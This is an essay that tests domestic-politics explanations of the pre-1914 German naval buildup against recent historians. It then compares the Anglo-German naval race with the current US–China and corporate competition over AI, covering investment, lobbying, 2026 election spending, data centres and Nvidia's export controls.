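1. Industrial growth weakened the landowners who dominated the Prussian state and enlarged a working class that voted for the Social Democrats.
2. Landowners and heavy industry had conflicting economic interests, but both feared the Social Democrats more than they feared each other.
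3. They therefore made an exchange. Industry got a fleet, landowners got higher duties on imported grain, and each got an ally against the Social Democrats.
4. The men who planned the fleet expected it to win over workers through jobs, trade and national pride, without giving them more political power. Historians call this social imperialism, the use of expansion abroad to win loyalty at home and weaken demands for reform.
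5. They also wanted a fleet that the Reichstag could not cut, so that the monarchy would depend less on parliament.
6. No foreign danger or ambition explains the fleet as well as these domestic aims do.

It would follow that Germany built the fleet mainly to protect its social order, and that the quarrel with Britain was a by-product. Berghahn's argument does not require the quarrel to be a by-product. According to Weir, Berghahn argues that Tirpitz meant to challenge Britain for mastery of the seas. In Berghahn's version, the fleet would strengthen the monarchy at home through success abroad.

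### Did fear of the Social Democrats unite landowners and industry?

The Social Democrats had won more votes than any other party at every Reichstag election since 1890. Landowners and industrialists had co-operated before, when Bismarck gave both groups protective tariffs in 1879, an arrangement historians call the alliance of iron and rye. It broke down in the early 1890s, when Bismarck's successor, Leo von Caprivi, lowered the grain duties in a series of trade treaties. In the summer of 1897, just as Tirpitz was taking over the Navy Office, the Prussian finance minister Johannes von Miquel began trying to reunite the two groups, a plan known as *Sammlungspolitik*, the "politics of rallying together".

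The landowners were difficult to rally. In 1893 opponents of Caprivi's treaties founded the Agrarian League, which had over 200,000 members within two years. *Farmers, Capital, and the State in Germany, c. 1860–1914* (Fairbairn, 1991) quotes one of its founders, an estate agent called Ruprecht, who proposed going among the Social Democrats to make "a common front against the government". Ruprecht was threatening ministers more than planning an alliance, since the League saw cities as breeding grounds for socialism. But the League really was hostile to the government. It demanded a state monopoly of the grain trade, which ministers thought impossible. Under its influence, conservative deputies twice blocked a canal between the Rhine and the Elbe that the government badly wanted, and the government dismissed officials who had sided with them.

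Wehler and the historian Hans-Jürgen Puhle saw the League as a way for great landowners to control smaller farmers. Fairbairn disagrees, pointing out that many of its organisers were middle class and that peasants also sold grain, so they had their own reasons to want tariffs. Either way, fear of the growing Social Democrats did not stop the League from making trouble for the government.

### Did industry get ships in return for grain tariffs?

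The best evidence that votes for the fleet were exchanged for grain tariffs is the order of events. The Reichstag passed naval laws in 1898 and 1900, and in December 1902 it passed a tariff law that allowed for higher grain duties in future trade treaties. Most Conservatives had voted for the ships even though many landowners disliked the fleet, so they might reasonably have expected something in return.

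The delay of two years or more is not a serious objection, because Caprivi's treaties ran until the end of 1903 and the landowners could not have had their higher duties much sooner. In 1897 the government had also set up a committee of business and farming representatives to prepare for the next treaties. Gustav Schmoller, one of the fleet professors, thought the tariff was a favour to both sides. Grimmer-Solem shows that Schmoller complained in 1901 that officials had listened too much to iron manufacturers and owners of large estates. He thought the government was trying to please everyone inside and outside the Reichstag.

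But the agrarians and industrialists fought over the tariff. Torp (2010), in *The “Coalition of ‘Rye and Iron’” under the Pressure of Globalization*, cites newspaper articles from early 1902 with headlines about cutting the duties on industrial goods and about an alliance between free traders and agrarians. The industrialists also disagreed among themselves, and their Central Association split into three groups. The final law gave the Agrarian League less than it had demanded. Historian Richard J. Evans's outline, *Imperial Germany 1890-1914*, concludes that there is no evidence of an alliance of iron and rye in either the naval law of 1898 or the tariff of 1902.

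This objection may be too strong for the tariff, which did protect both groups, but it is a good objection to the link between the tariff and the fleet. An exchange would require landowners to have voted for ships because they expected higher duties, and nobody has produced a document in which they agreed to do so. Kehr's defenders could reply that politicians seldom write such bargains down. They could also look at how deputies voted. *Parties and interests in the ‘marriage of iron and rye’* (Schonhardt-Bailey, 1998) tested whether deputies in four Reichstag votes on trade followed their parties or their constituents' economic interests, and found that the effect of each changed over time. But those votes concerned only trade policy, so even a solid tariff alliance would not show that landowners had supported the fleet in exchange for higher duties.

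Eley's *Sammlungspolitik, Social Imperialism and the Navy Law of 1898* gives a more plausible account of Miquel's policy. It describes a series of compensations that ministers offered under pressure from powerful interests, rather than a carefully designed scheme. On this view, the government gave favours to both landowners and industrialists in the hope that both would support it, so the two groups did not need to agree on terms for exchanging battleships for grain tariffs.

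The value of the tariff is uncertain as well. Fairbairn cites studies which found that the grain duties of the 1870s barely affected German prices, because foreign exporters absorbed most of the cost. One League activist later admitted that he did not expect to gain much from the new trade treaties, but was pleased that people would now call Germany an "agriculture- and industry-state" instead of just an industrial one. This evidence weakens the idea of an economic bargain but fits the broader claim quite well, since landowners evidently cared about their standing in the country as well as the price of grain.

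### What did the Centre gain?

Landowners and heavy industry could not have carried the fleet by themselves, because both naval laws depended on the Catholic Centre's votes.

Kehr knew this, and argued that the compromise between industry and the landowners gave the Centre political hegemony, because no government could do without it. His defenders could add that many of the Centre's rural voters also wanted grain duties, so the party had something to gain from a government that raised tariffs. In 1897 Lujo Brentano connected the southern Centre's hostility to naval plans with the extreme protectionism then common in Bavaria.

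This reply makes the exchange more believable, but it creates a problem for Berghahn and Wehler. The Centre was not a natural guardian of the Prussian order, since Bismarck had spent much of the 1870s persecuting the Catholic Church. It also demanded concessions each time in return for its votes. Relying on those votes for battleships is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fleet was meant to free the monarchy from the Reichstag.

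### How seriously did Tirpitz take the remedy against socialism?

Berghahn and Wehler rely heavily on a letter Tirpitz wrote in December 1895, before he took over the Navy Office. He told Albrecht von Stosch, a former head of the Admiralty, that Germany would soon cease to be a great power unless it developed its "sea interests", meaning its trade, shipping, colonies and navy. He said one advantage was that this great national task and the profits from it would be a "strong palliative against educated and uneducated Social Democrats". He used the same argument in a memorandum of 3 January 1896.

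Rolf Hobson (1996), in *The German School of Naval Thought*, thinks the remark reveals more about Tirpitz's career than about German society. Tirpitz had argued unsuccessfully for a battle fleet on military grounds, so he was trying other arguments. He had probably borrowed this one. In November 1894 Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval historian whom Tirpitz admired, had called national rivalry "the true antidote to what is bad in socialism". In August 1895 Tirpitz's boyhood friend Curt von Maltzahn, another naval officer, wrote to him that the fleet would help solve the social question by opening the way for German expansion overseas. Max Weber publicly made a similar case about workers' livelihoods in December 1897.

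Hobson makes a good case that Tirpitz borrowed the idea, but Tirpitz could still have believed it. Stosch had retired and had no vote on the navy, so Tirpitz had less reason to flatter him than to flatter a deputy. It is reasonable to conclude that Tirpitz hoped the fleet would have this effect. But the domestic explanation requires that he would have dropped the fleet if he had expected no effect on the Social Democrats, and the remark does not show that. He first warned about Germany's decline, then introduced this advantage with "not least".

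Tirpitz's statements after he gained real power are more revealing. On 15 June 1897 he told the Kaiser that the building plan should strengthen Germany's political power against England, and that everything depended on a battle fleet between Heligoland and the Thames. By Hobson's account, he argued from the threat of Britain both then and in a memorandum the following month. The Kaiser feared socialists, so he would have been a good audience for the domestic argument.

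Schmoller offers another test. He had spent decades on social reform because he feared revolution, so he had as much reason as anyone to want the fleet as a remedy for class conflict. Grimmer-Solem finds almost no sign of this motive in his naval writings. Schmoller worried that Britain, Russia and the United States were dividing up the world and closing their markets to Germany. He wanted a settler colony in southern Brazil and a customs union with Germany's smaller neighbours. Kehr thought men like Schmoller had supported the fleet for vague reasons and failed to see the domestic purposes of the classes that profited from it. Schmoller's reasons were clear, but Kehr could still be right that others used him. Showing that requires evidence about those others, and Heeringen had also talked to Schmoller about trade and power.

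Some fleet supporters did connect the navy with workers' welfare. Eley points out that some of them wanted social reform along with expansion, whereas Wehler's theory is about rulers who wanted expansion instead of reform. A liberal who hoped that a strong Germany would bring workers higher wages and more rights was not defending the old order.

### Was the fleet meant to escape parliament?

The case for this is better. After the amendment of 1912, Germany was due to have about sixty large ships by 1920. Each ship was to serve for 20 years, so the navy would have needed three replacements a year indefinitely, which was the rate Tirpitz wanted. Hobson, who rejects much of the social explanation, agrees that the fleet would then have been beyond the control of changing Reichstag majorities.

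Tirpitz's reasons for wanting this are less clear. Berghahn sees an attempt to strengthen the monarchy against parliament, but any navy minister would like a guaranteed programme. Britain's Naval Defence Act also bound later ministers, and nobody argues that Lord Salisbury meant it to protect the monarchy from the Commons. However, the British plan ended after a few years, while the German one had no end date. This gives Berghahn's reading some support, particularly since army officers and courtiers had long resented the Reichstag's control over military spending.

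The naval laws did not take the Reichstag out of naval policy, whatever Tirpitz intended, since he still needed it for amendments, yearly budgets and new taxes. This does not refute Berghahn, who says that the strategy decayed, because Tirpitz could have had such a plan and failed to carry it out. But the failure is not evidence that he had one.

### Was Britain only a by-product?

A wish to impress voters could explain why Germany wanted a large navy, but not why it gave priority to a battle fleet. Hobson thinks most Reichstag deputies would have voted just as willingly for cruisers if the experts had asked for them. Maltzahn wanted to build cruisers for overseas service first and the battle fleet later. These cruisers could have visited German merchants around the world and given newspapers plenty to write about, and the open rivalry with Britain would probably have taken longer to develop.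 If Germany's rulers had mainly wanted glory and domestic peace, his plan would have suited them at least as well.

The navy was going to grow in any case. In April 1897, before Tirpitz presented his plan, the Kaiser ordered his naval officials to design a fleet half as large as those of France and Russia combined. Tirpitz made Britain the intended opponent instead. Hobson therefore names three necessary conditions: an emperor who wanted ships and could choose his ministers, a middle class that wanted expansion and resented Britain, and a theory of sea power that Tirpitz used to decide what to build.

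Bernhard von Bülow, the foreign secretary and later chancellor, also had foreign aims. According to *David Kaiser on the aims of German expansionism*, Bülow's main worry when he introduced the second naval law in December 1899 was that Germany might miss its share when the powers divided up the weaker empires. He was speaking in public and wanted votes, so his words need the same caution as Tirpitz's remark about the Social Democrats. But in private he also treated Britain as the chief obstacle to German policy, and there is no sign that he thought of the rivalry as a show for voters.

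Kehr's defenders can take one strong reply from Hobson himself. Tirpitz observed in his notes for the meeting of June 1897 that an enemy might never come near the German coast and could cut off two thirds to three quarters of the country's imports in the Channel and north of Britain. He added, "But this is not my business," and so left a large gap in his strategy. If the fleet could not do the job he gave it, its real purpose may have been domestic.

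Hobson answers that career and institutional interests are enough to explain the mistake. The army had overshadowed the navy since 1871, and naval officers wanted a role worthy of a great power. The new theory gave them one, and it made Tirpitz one of the most powerful men in Germany, so he had good reason not to look closely at its weaknesses. This explanation is more convincing than a hidden domestic purpose because it accounts for why Tirpitz kept defending the strategy in private and after the war, when there was no monarchy left to protect.

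### Snyder's model of vote trading

The political scientist Jack Snyder kept Kehr's interest groups in his explanation but did not assume that anyone planned the outcome. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), which compares Germany with Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, he argued that groups with narrow interests trade support until the country has taken on more than any of them wanted. In Germany, landowners got grain tariffs that antagonised Russia, heavy industry and the navy got a fleet that antagonised Britain, and the army got plans for a rapid offensive that made war more dangerous for everyone.

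Suppose each of these three groups has one favourite policy, which would make that group better off by 5 and each of the other two worse off by 2. Any group can block a change.

| Situation | Landowners | Industry and navy | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fleet only | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| Fleet and tariffs | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| All three policies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, and foreign powers combine | −2 | −2 | −2 |
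| Industry and the navy then give up the fleet | 3 | −4 | 3 |

The other groups would block a fleet on its own, and the army would block a deal that left it out. All three groups can accept the full package, because each gains 5 and loses 4, for a net gain of 1. When the three policies together drive foreign powers into a common front, each group loses another 3 and ends up at −2, worse off than with no policies at all. If industry and the navy give up the fleet to break the front, they fall from −2 to −4 while the others rise to 3, so each group would prefer that one of the others give up its policy.

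On these numbers, the groups could still agree to drop all their policies and return to zero. Snyder argues that they don't because they have justified their policies to the public with exaggerated stories about foreign threats and the benefits of expansion. Over time, the public and many of the leaders come to believe these stories. Rival powers may also stay suspicious for years after a policy has changed.

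Parts of the German case fit very well, with powerful groups keeping what they valued and leaving others to deal with the consequences. By 1907 Britain had settled its main quarrels with France and Russia, the outcome German diplomats most wanted to avoid. Bönker writes that successive chancellors and most of the civilian foreign policy elite wanted a naval agreement with Britain, but that Tirpitz could veto one. Landowners accepted the ships and then refused the inheritance tax.

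The army fits the model much less well. It asked for relatively little money before 1912, and its generals drew up their war plans in secret and needed no one's vote, so they did not have to bargain for them. The fleet also did not create the alliance between France and Russia, which dates from 1894, when German grain duties were falling. The model also depends on the landowners having consented to the fleet because of the tariff, which is the weakest part of Kehr's account. Snyder's version is still easier to defend than Kehr's, because loose mutual tolerance would produce much the same result as an agreed bargain.

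Britain differed from Germany mainly in who could block a government's plans. British landowners had lost their protection against foreign grain in 1846, and most of the country's industry and commerce depended on free trade. A cabinet needed a majority in the Commons and then had to face the voters, so it could not simply give every powerful group what it wanted and ignore the total cost. In the January 1910 election, the Unionists offered tariffs and more battleships, a package rather like the German one. They gained many seats but not enough to form a government.

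Even so, Britain built a bigger fleet than Germany. A country can therefore build a large navy without vote trading, and Britain, an island that imported most of its wheat, had good reason to want one. The advantage of the British system was that it let ministers choose between commitments. They settled their disputes with France and Russia and concentrated on the German fleet. A German chancellor who tried to make a similar choice had to overcome opposition from Tirpitz and the Kaiser.

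### What the domestic explanation still accounts for

The thesis remains useful for explaining how Germany paid for the fleet. Kehr was right that understanding the fleet requires asking which classes gained from it and which paid for it. Ministers would not form a governing majority with the Social Democrats, so they needed the Conservatives, the Centre or both, and these parties could protect their own supporters. The 1909 tax settlement is the clearest example, and it limited how far Germany could match British spending.

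It also helps explain why so few powerful people examined the strategy. Hobson thinks it highly unlikely that the Kaiser, Bülow or the broader public understood the calculations behind a fleet against Britain. Many of them had other reasons to like the fleet. An industrialist could value the orders, and a conservative official could hope the fleet would make workers more patriotic, without asking whether it could break a distant blockade.

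The domestic order also made the programme hard to reverse. A Reichstag majority for cutting back the naval laws would almost certainly have needed Social Democratic votes, and no chancellor before 1914 was willing to govern with that party.

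## Do similar interests sustain the competition over AI?

Writers looking for a precedent for the competition over artificial intelligence usually choose nuclear weapons or the Cold War. Hardly any seem to have compared AI companies in detail with Krupp, Vickers or the navy leagues. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects comparisons with electricity and the printing press in favour of nuclear, chemical and biological technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares the rivalry between the United States and China to the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s, and the rivalry among American companies to the mafia feuds of the same period. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), however, look back at arms races in general in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find two familiar dangers, that a rival will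 pull ahead or that the race will start a war, and a new one, that people will lose control of machines far more intelligent than they are.

LSE's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry?* argues that when historians revise their account of a past event, modern comparisons based on it should change too. The piece is not about AI, but its argument applies to the comparison between naval manufacturers and AI companies. If manufacturers had driven the naval race, it would be natural to suspect AI companies of driving the competition over AI. But recent historians give the manufacturers a much smaller part, so AI companies should also be judged by what they have actually changed.

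### Who pays

Private investors pay for most AI development, which is the largest difference from the naval race. The figures below come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) and Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*.

| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US private investment in AI | 2025 | nearly $300 billion |
| Computing clusters built by the biggest US technology companies | 2026 | about $670 billion |
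| US federal AI contracts | 2026 | more than $7 billion |
| Reported Chinese programme for AI and data centres | five years | $295 billion |

The rows measure different things and cannot be added up, but federal contracts are clearly tiny compared with private spending. AI systems also have civilian buyers, which dreadnoughts did not. American companies would probably keep competing for those buyers even if China dropped out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the only real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mainly between American companies. AGI means a system that could do most mental work at least as well as a capable person.

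No law commits AI companies to a fixed building programme, so they could stop building next year. But Congress cannot slow them down by refusing money, as the Commons could have done with the Admiralty. Opponents need a new law, or a local council willing to refuse a permit. In this respect they are in much the same position as German deputies after the Navy Law of 1898.

### Is China racing?

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, retells this story from the *New Yorker*. Altman's claim sounds much like Mulliner's warnings about Krupp, except that Mulliner was broadly right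 about Krupp's workshops.

The article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, and others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also not moved to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need to do.

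Transformer, a publication on AI policy, discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also funded policy institutes that helped shape American controls on chip exports, and has close links with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. But the article criticises both Anthropic's and OpenAI's use of the China argument.

Some people who don't sell chips or models also think the rivalry is a good reason for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, warns that China favours arms control on AI because it is behind and because it intends to cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and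 International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", but still accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. China is a serious competitor in AI, and an American government would worry about that without prompting from companies. The evidence that Beijing is racing towards AGI in order to dominate the world is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on such a race. The reported Chinese programme averages $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the biggest American companies are spending in 2026, although the Chinese figure leaves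 out much of what private firms there spend.

In 1908 British ministers could read the German naval law and count the ships in it, yet the Admiralty still badly misjudged when those ships would be ready. AI has no such schedule, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Confident estimates of China's progress therefore deserve more doubt than McKenna's did.

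Belief in an AI race may also help to create one. In the summer of 2025 the American government opened a published plan by saying that the country was racing for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds Beijing similarly willing to sacrifice regulation. Tirpitz and Fisher likewise each used the other's fleet to justify his own.

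### What the China argument has achieved

Before 1914 arms firms wanted orders from the state, whereas most AI companies would rather it left them alone. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In its comments on the 2025 action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on its training data.

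*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses frequently invoked national rivalry. The chief executive of one small company warned senators against adopting regulation like China's. According to the study, several senators then took up the link between unrestricted development and American values. This suggests that industry may have influenced how senators saw the competition, but American officials had worried about Chinese AI since at least 2017, when Beijing announced that it aimed to become a world leader in the field by 2030.

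In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but opponents had several other arguments, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China was effective.

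A 2026 decision comes closer to the ideal test, in which a written plan exists before the pressure begins. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May setting up a voluntary system for federal agencies to review advanced AI models. He postponed it at the last moment and told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Ferguson cites a *Politico* report that David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief AI adviser, had opposed the order. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit new models 30 days before release. Sacks has invested in AI companies, according to Transformer, and someone with his views and access could evidently change a government text. But the original order was also voluntary, so the change was fairly small, and Trump may have needed little persuading.

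Other officials also came from the industry. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a director at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. Because they moved into government, they have a more direct say in policy than Dawson and Ottley had after leaving government for companies.

The closest match to the old naval contractors is the few companies that sell AI to the armed forces. Palantir and Scale AI both cited China when they pressed for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. The Pentagon's yearly request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. As with Vickers after 1909, the fact that these companies gained does not show that the Pentagon would have asked for less without them.

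The industry also lost a campaign in December 2025 for a federal ban on state AI laws, partly because Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon opposed it. State legislators had introduced about 370 AI measures in 2026 by June, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers.

### The elections of November 2026

Much of the industry's political money went into super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give to candidates directly. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched the largest, Leading the Future, in August 2025, and it had raised more than $125 million by June 2026. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) says the industry aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

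The industry met more resistance than it had probably expected. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* in late October that the industry's groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts election spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of 6 November. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted more safety rules or were hostile to the big AI companies spent $44.4 million, about 60 per cent more. The industry's side spent less than a quarter of what Leading the Future alone had raised.

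*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. Most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two groups on the other side opposed a total of eleven candidates, all of whom lost.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the Democrats won by a landslide. On the morning after the vote they seemed likely to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and many Republicans lost races in which AI money played no part. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim, who edits Transformer and co-wrote the paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, nevertheless doubts that AI decided many votes outside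 certain local contests. The poll result and Hashim's view could both be correct, since a voter can care about an issue without changing sides over it.

Politicians may draw the stronger conclusion anyway, as Liberal MPs did after the Croydon by-election in 1909. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and to pass tough safety rules early in 2027, though Trump would still have to sign them.

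The AI industry was also divided. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the campaign spending as a reflection of political divisions among AI companies. Coventry and Armstrong competed for contracts, but neither campaigned for a smaller fleet.

### Are data centres like overbuilt shipyards?

By 1907 German yards had expanded so far that they needed warship orders to stay open. American technology companies now spend about 2 per cent of national income a year on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. Ferguson calculates that if spending reached $9 trillion over five years, the top of the range he considers, a 10 per cent return would require annual profits of $900 billion on revenue of about $2.7 trillion. He calls this ambitious and expects companies to borrow a growing share of the money they invest.

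Owners under that kind of pressure have a strong motive to ask the government for help. But a shipyard with an idle slipway needs another ship to build. The owner of an idle data centre needs customers, and may want more people to use AI without wanting to build a second centre. The companies that design chips and construct data centres are more like the shipyards, because their income depends on new construction.

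If civilian demand for AI fell, its builders might turn to the armed forces, as the German yards did. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes a boom in defence technology and a blurring of the boundary between civil and military work. But the American government buys far too little AI to replace private demand. If the big companies cut their 2026 building plans by a tenth, spending would fall by $67 billion, more than nine times the value of federal AI contracts.

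Shipyard towns wanted battleships, but local voters in the United States have often opposed data centres. In November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry, according to Gage. If surplus capacity creates pressure for more building, that pressure has not yet won local support. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

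### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Nvidia designs the chips on which most advanced AI runs, so it is about as important to its customers as Krupp's armour was to German shipbuilders. Since 2022, American export controls have restricted which chips China can buy. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks similarly argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. That may be true, but Nvidia also sells the most chips when China is allowed to buy them.

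On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that some senators accused him of lying about sales in China. Senators were also concerned about Chinese developers who remotely use American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

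Critics of Krupp and Vickers would have recognised the complaint, but they mostly objected to the arms race itself, whereas several of Huang's questioners wanted to win one. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted to restrain AI development at home and keep American chips from the Chinese military.

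Rivalry therefore encourages American companies to buy more chips, but it also gives Congress a reason to close the Chinese market to Nvidia. The armour makers' patent pool faced no such restriction. Vickers did give up foreign sales of submarines, but in exchange for a virtual monopoly at home. Export controls give Nvidia nothing in return for its lost customers, so it has good reason to resist them.

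Nvidia does have powerful allies in government. Huang told the senators that Trump had called him twice in November while Huang was briefly away from his post. Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have officials reassure the company's board about Huang's return. Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put its profits ahead of national security. The answer may lie partly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom the committee is prepared to subpoena if he does not appear on 17 December.

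### Where is the AI league?

No popular movement for faster AI resembles a navy league. The nearest thing is probably the American Edge Project, which Meta helps to fund. In 2025 it argued in television and Facebook advertisements that America was in an AI race with China and had to protect its edge. The German Navy League also began with a patriotic appeal backed by industrial money, but hundreds of thousands of Germans then joined it. Nothing suggests that Americans are organising locally to demand more data centres.

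Polls help explain this. In one that Ferguson cited in June 2026, two thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI, and 76 per cent thought it needed regulation. Among Trump voters, 60 per cent were worried and almost 80 per cent wanted more regulation. In an Economist/YouGov poll, two thirds of people aged 18 to 29 said they would prefer a slower pace.

Such answers are easy to give, but people have also acted on them. In 2025 local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion, according to the monitoring group Data Center Watch. In May 2026 people demonstrated at the Utah State Capitol against another project. Organised public feeling mostly favours restraint on AI, which it almost never did on battleships.

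Americans can worry about China and want tight controls on chips, yet still vote against a local data centre, much as British voters liked having the fleet but expected others to pay for it. Governments could probably still rouse public support with news of a sudden Chinese advance, but they would find it harder to turn that support into permission to build data centres.

One of the leading AI companies has asked for a slower pace, whereas nobody at Krupp or Vickers is known to have asked for fewer battleships. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Ferguson (2026) quotes this in *AIpocalypse Now* and adds that nearly everyone suddenly seemed to agree. Amodei wanted outside evaluators placed in the leading companies, common safety standards among democracies, and co-ordination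 with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

Amodei's proposal might suit Anthropic commercially, since a company near the front loses less from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. The proposal also depends on the United States staying ahead of China. In May Anthropic had called for tighter export controls to "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Nvidia cites the same rivalry to argue for selling more chips abroad, and Leading the Future cites it to oppose regulation. By contrast, nearly everyone in Britain who pointed to the German fleet in 1909 wanted more ships and disagreed only about how many.
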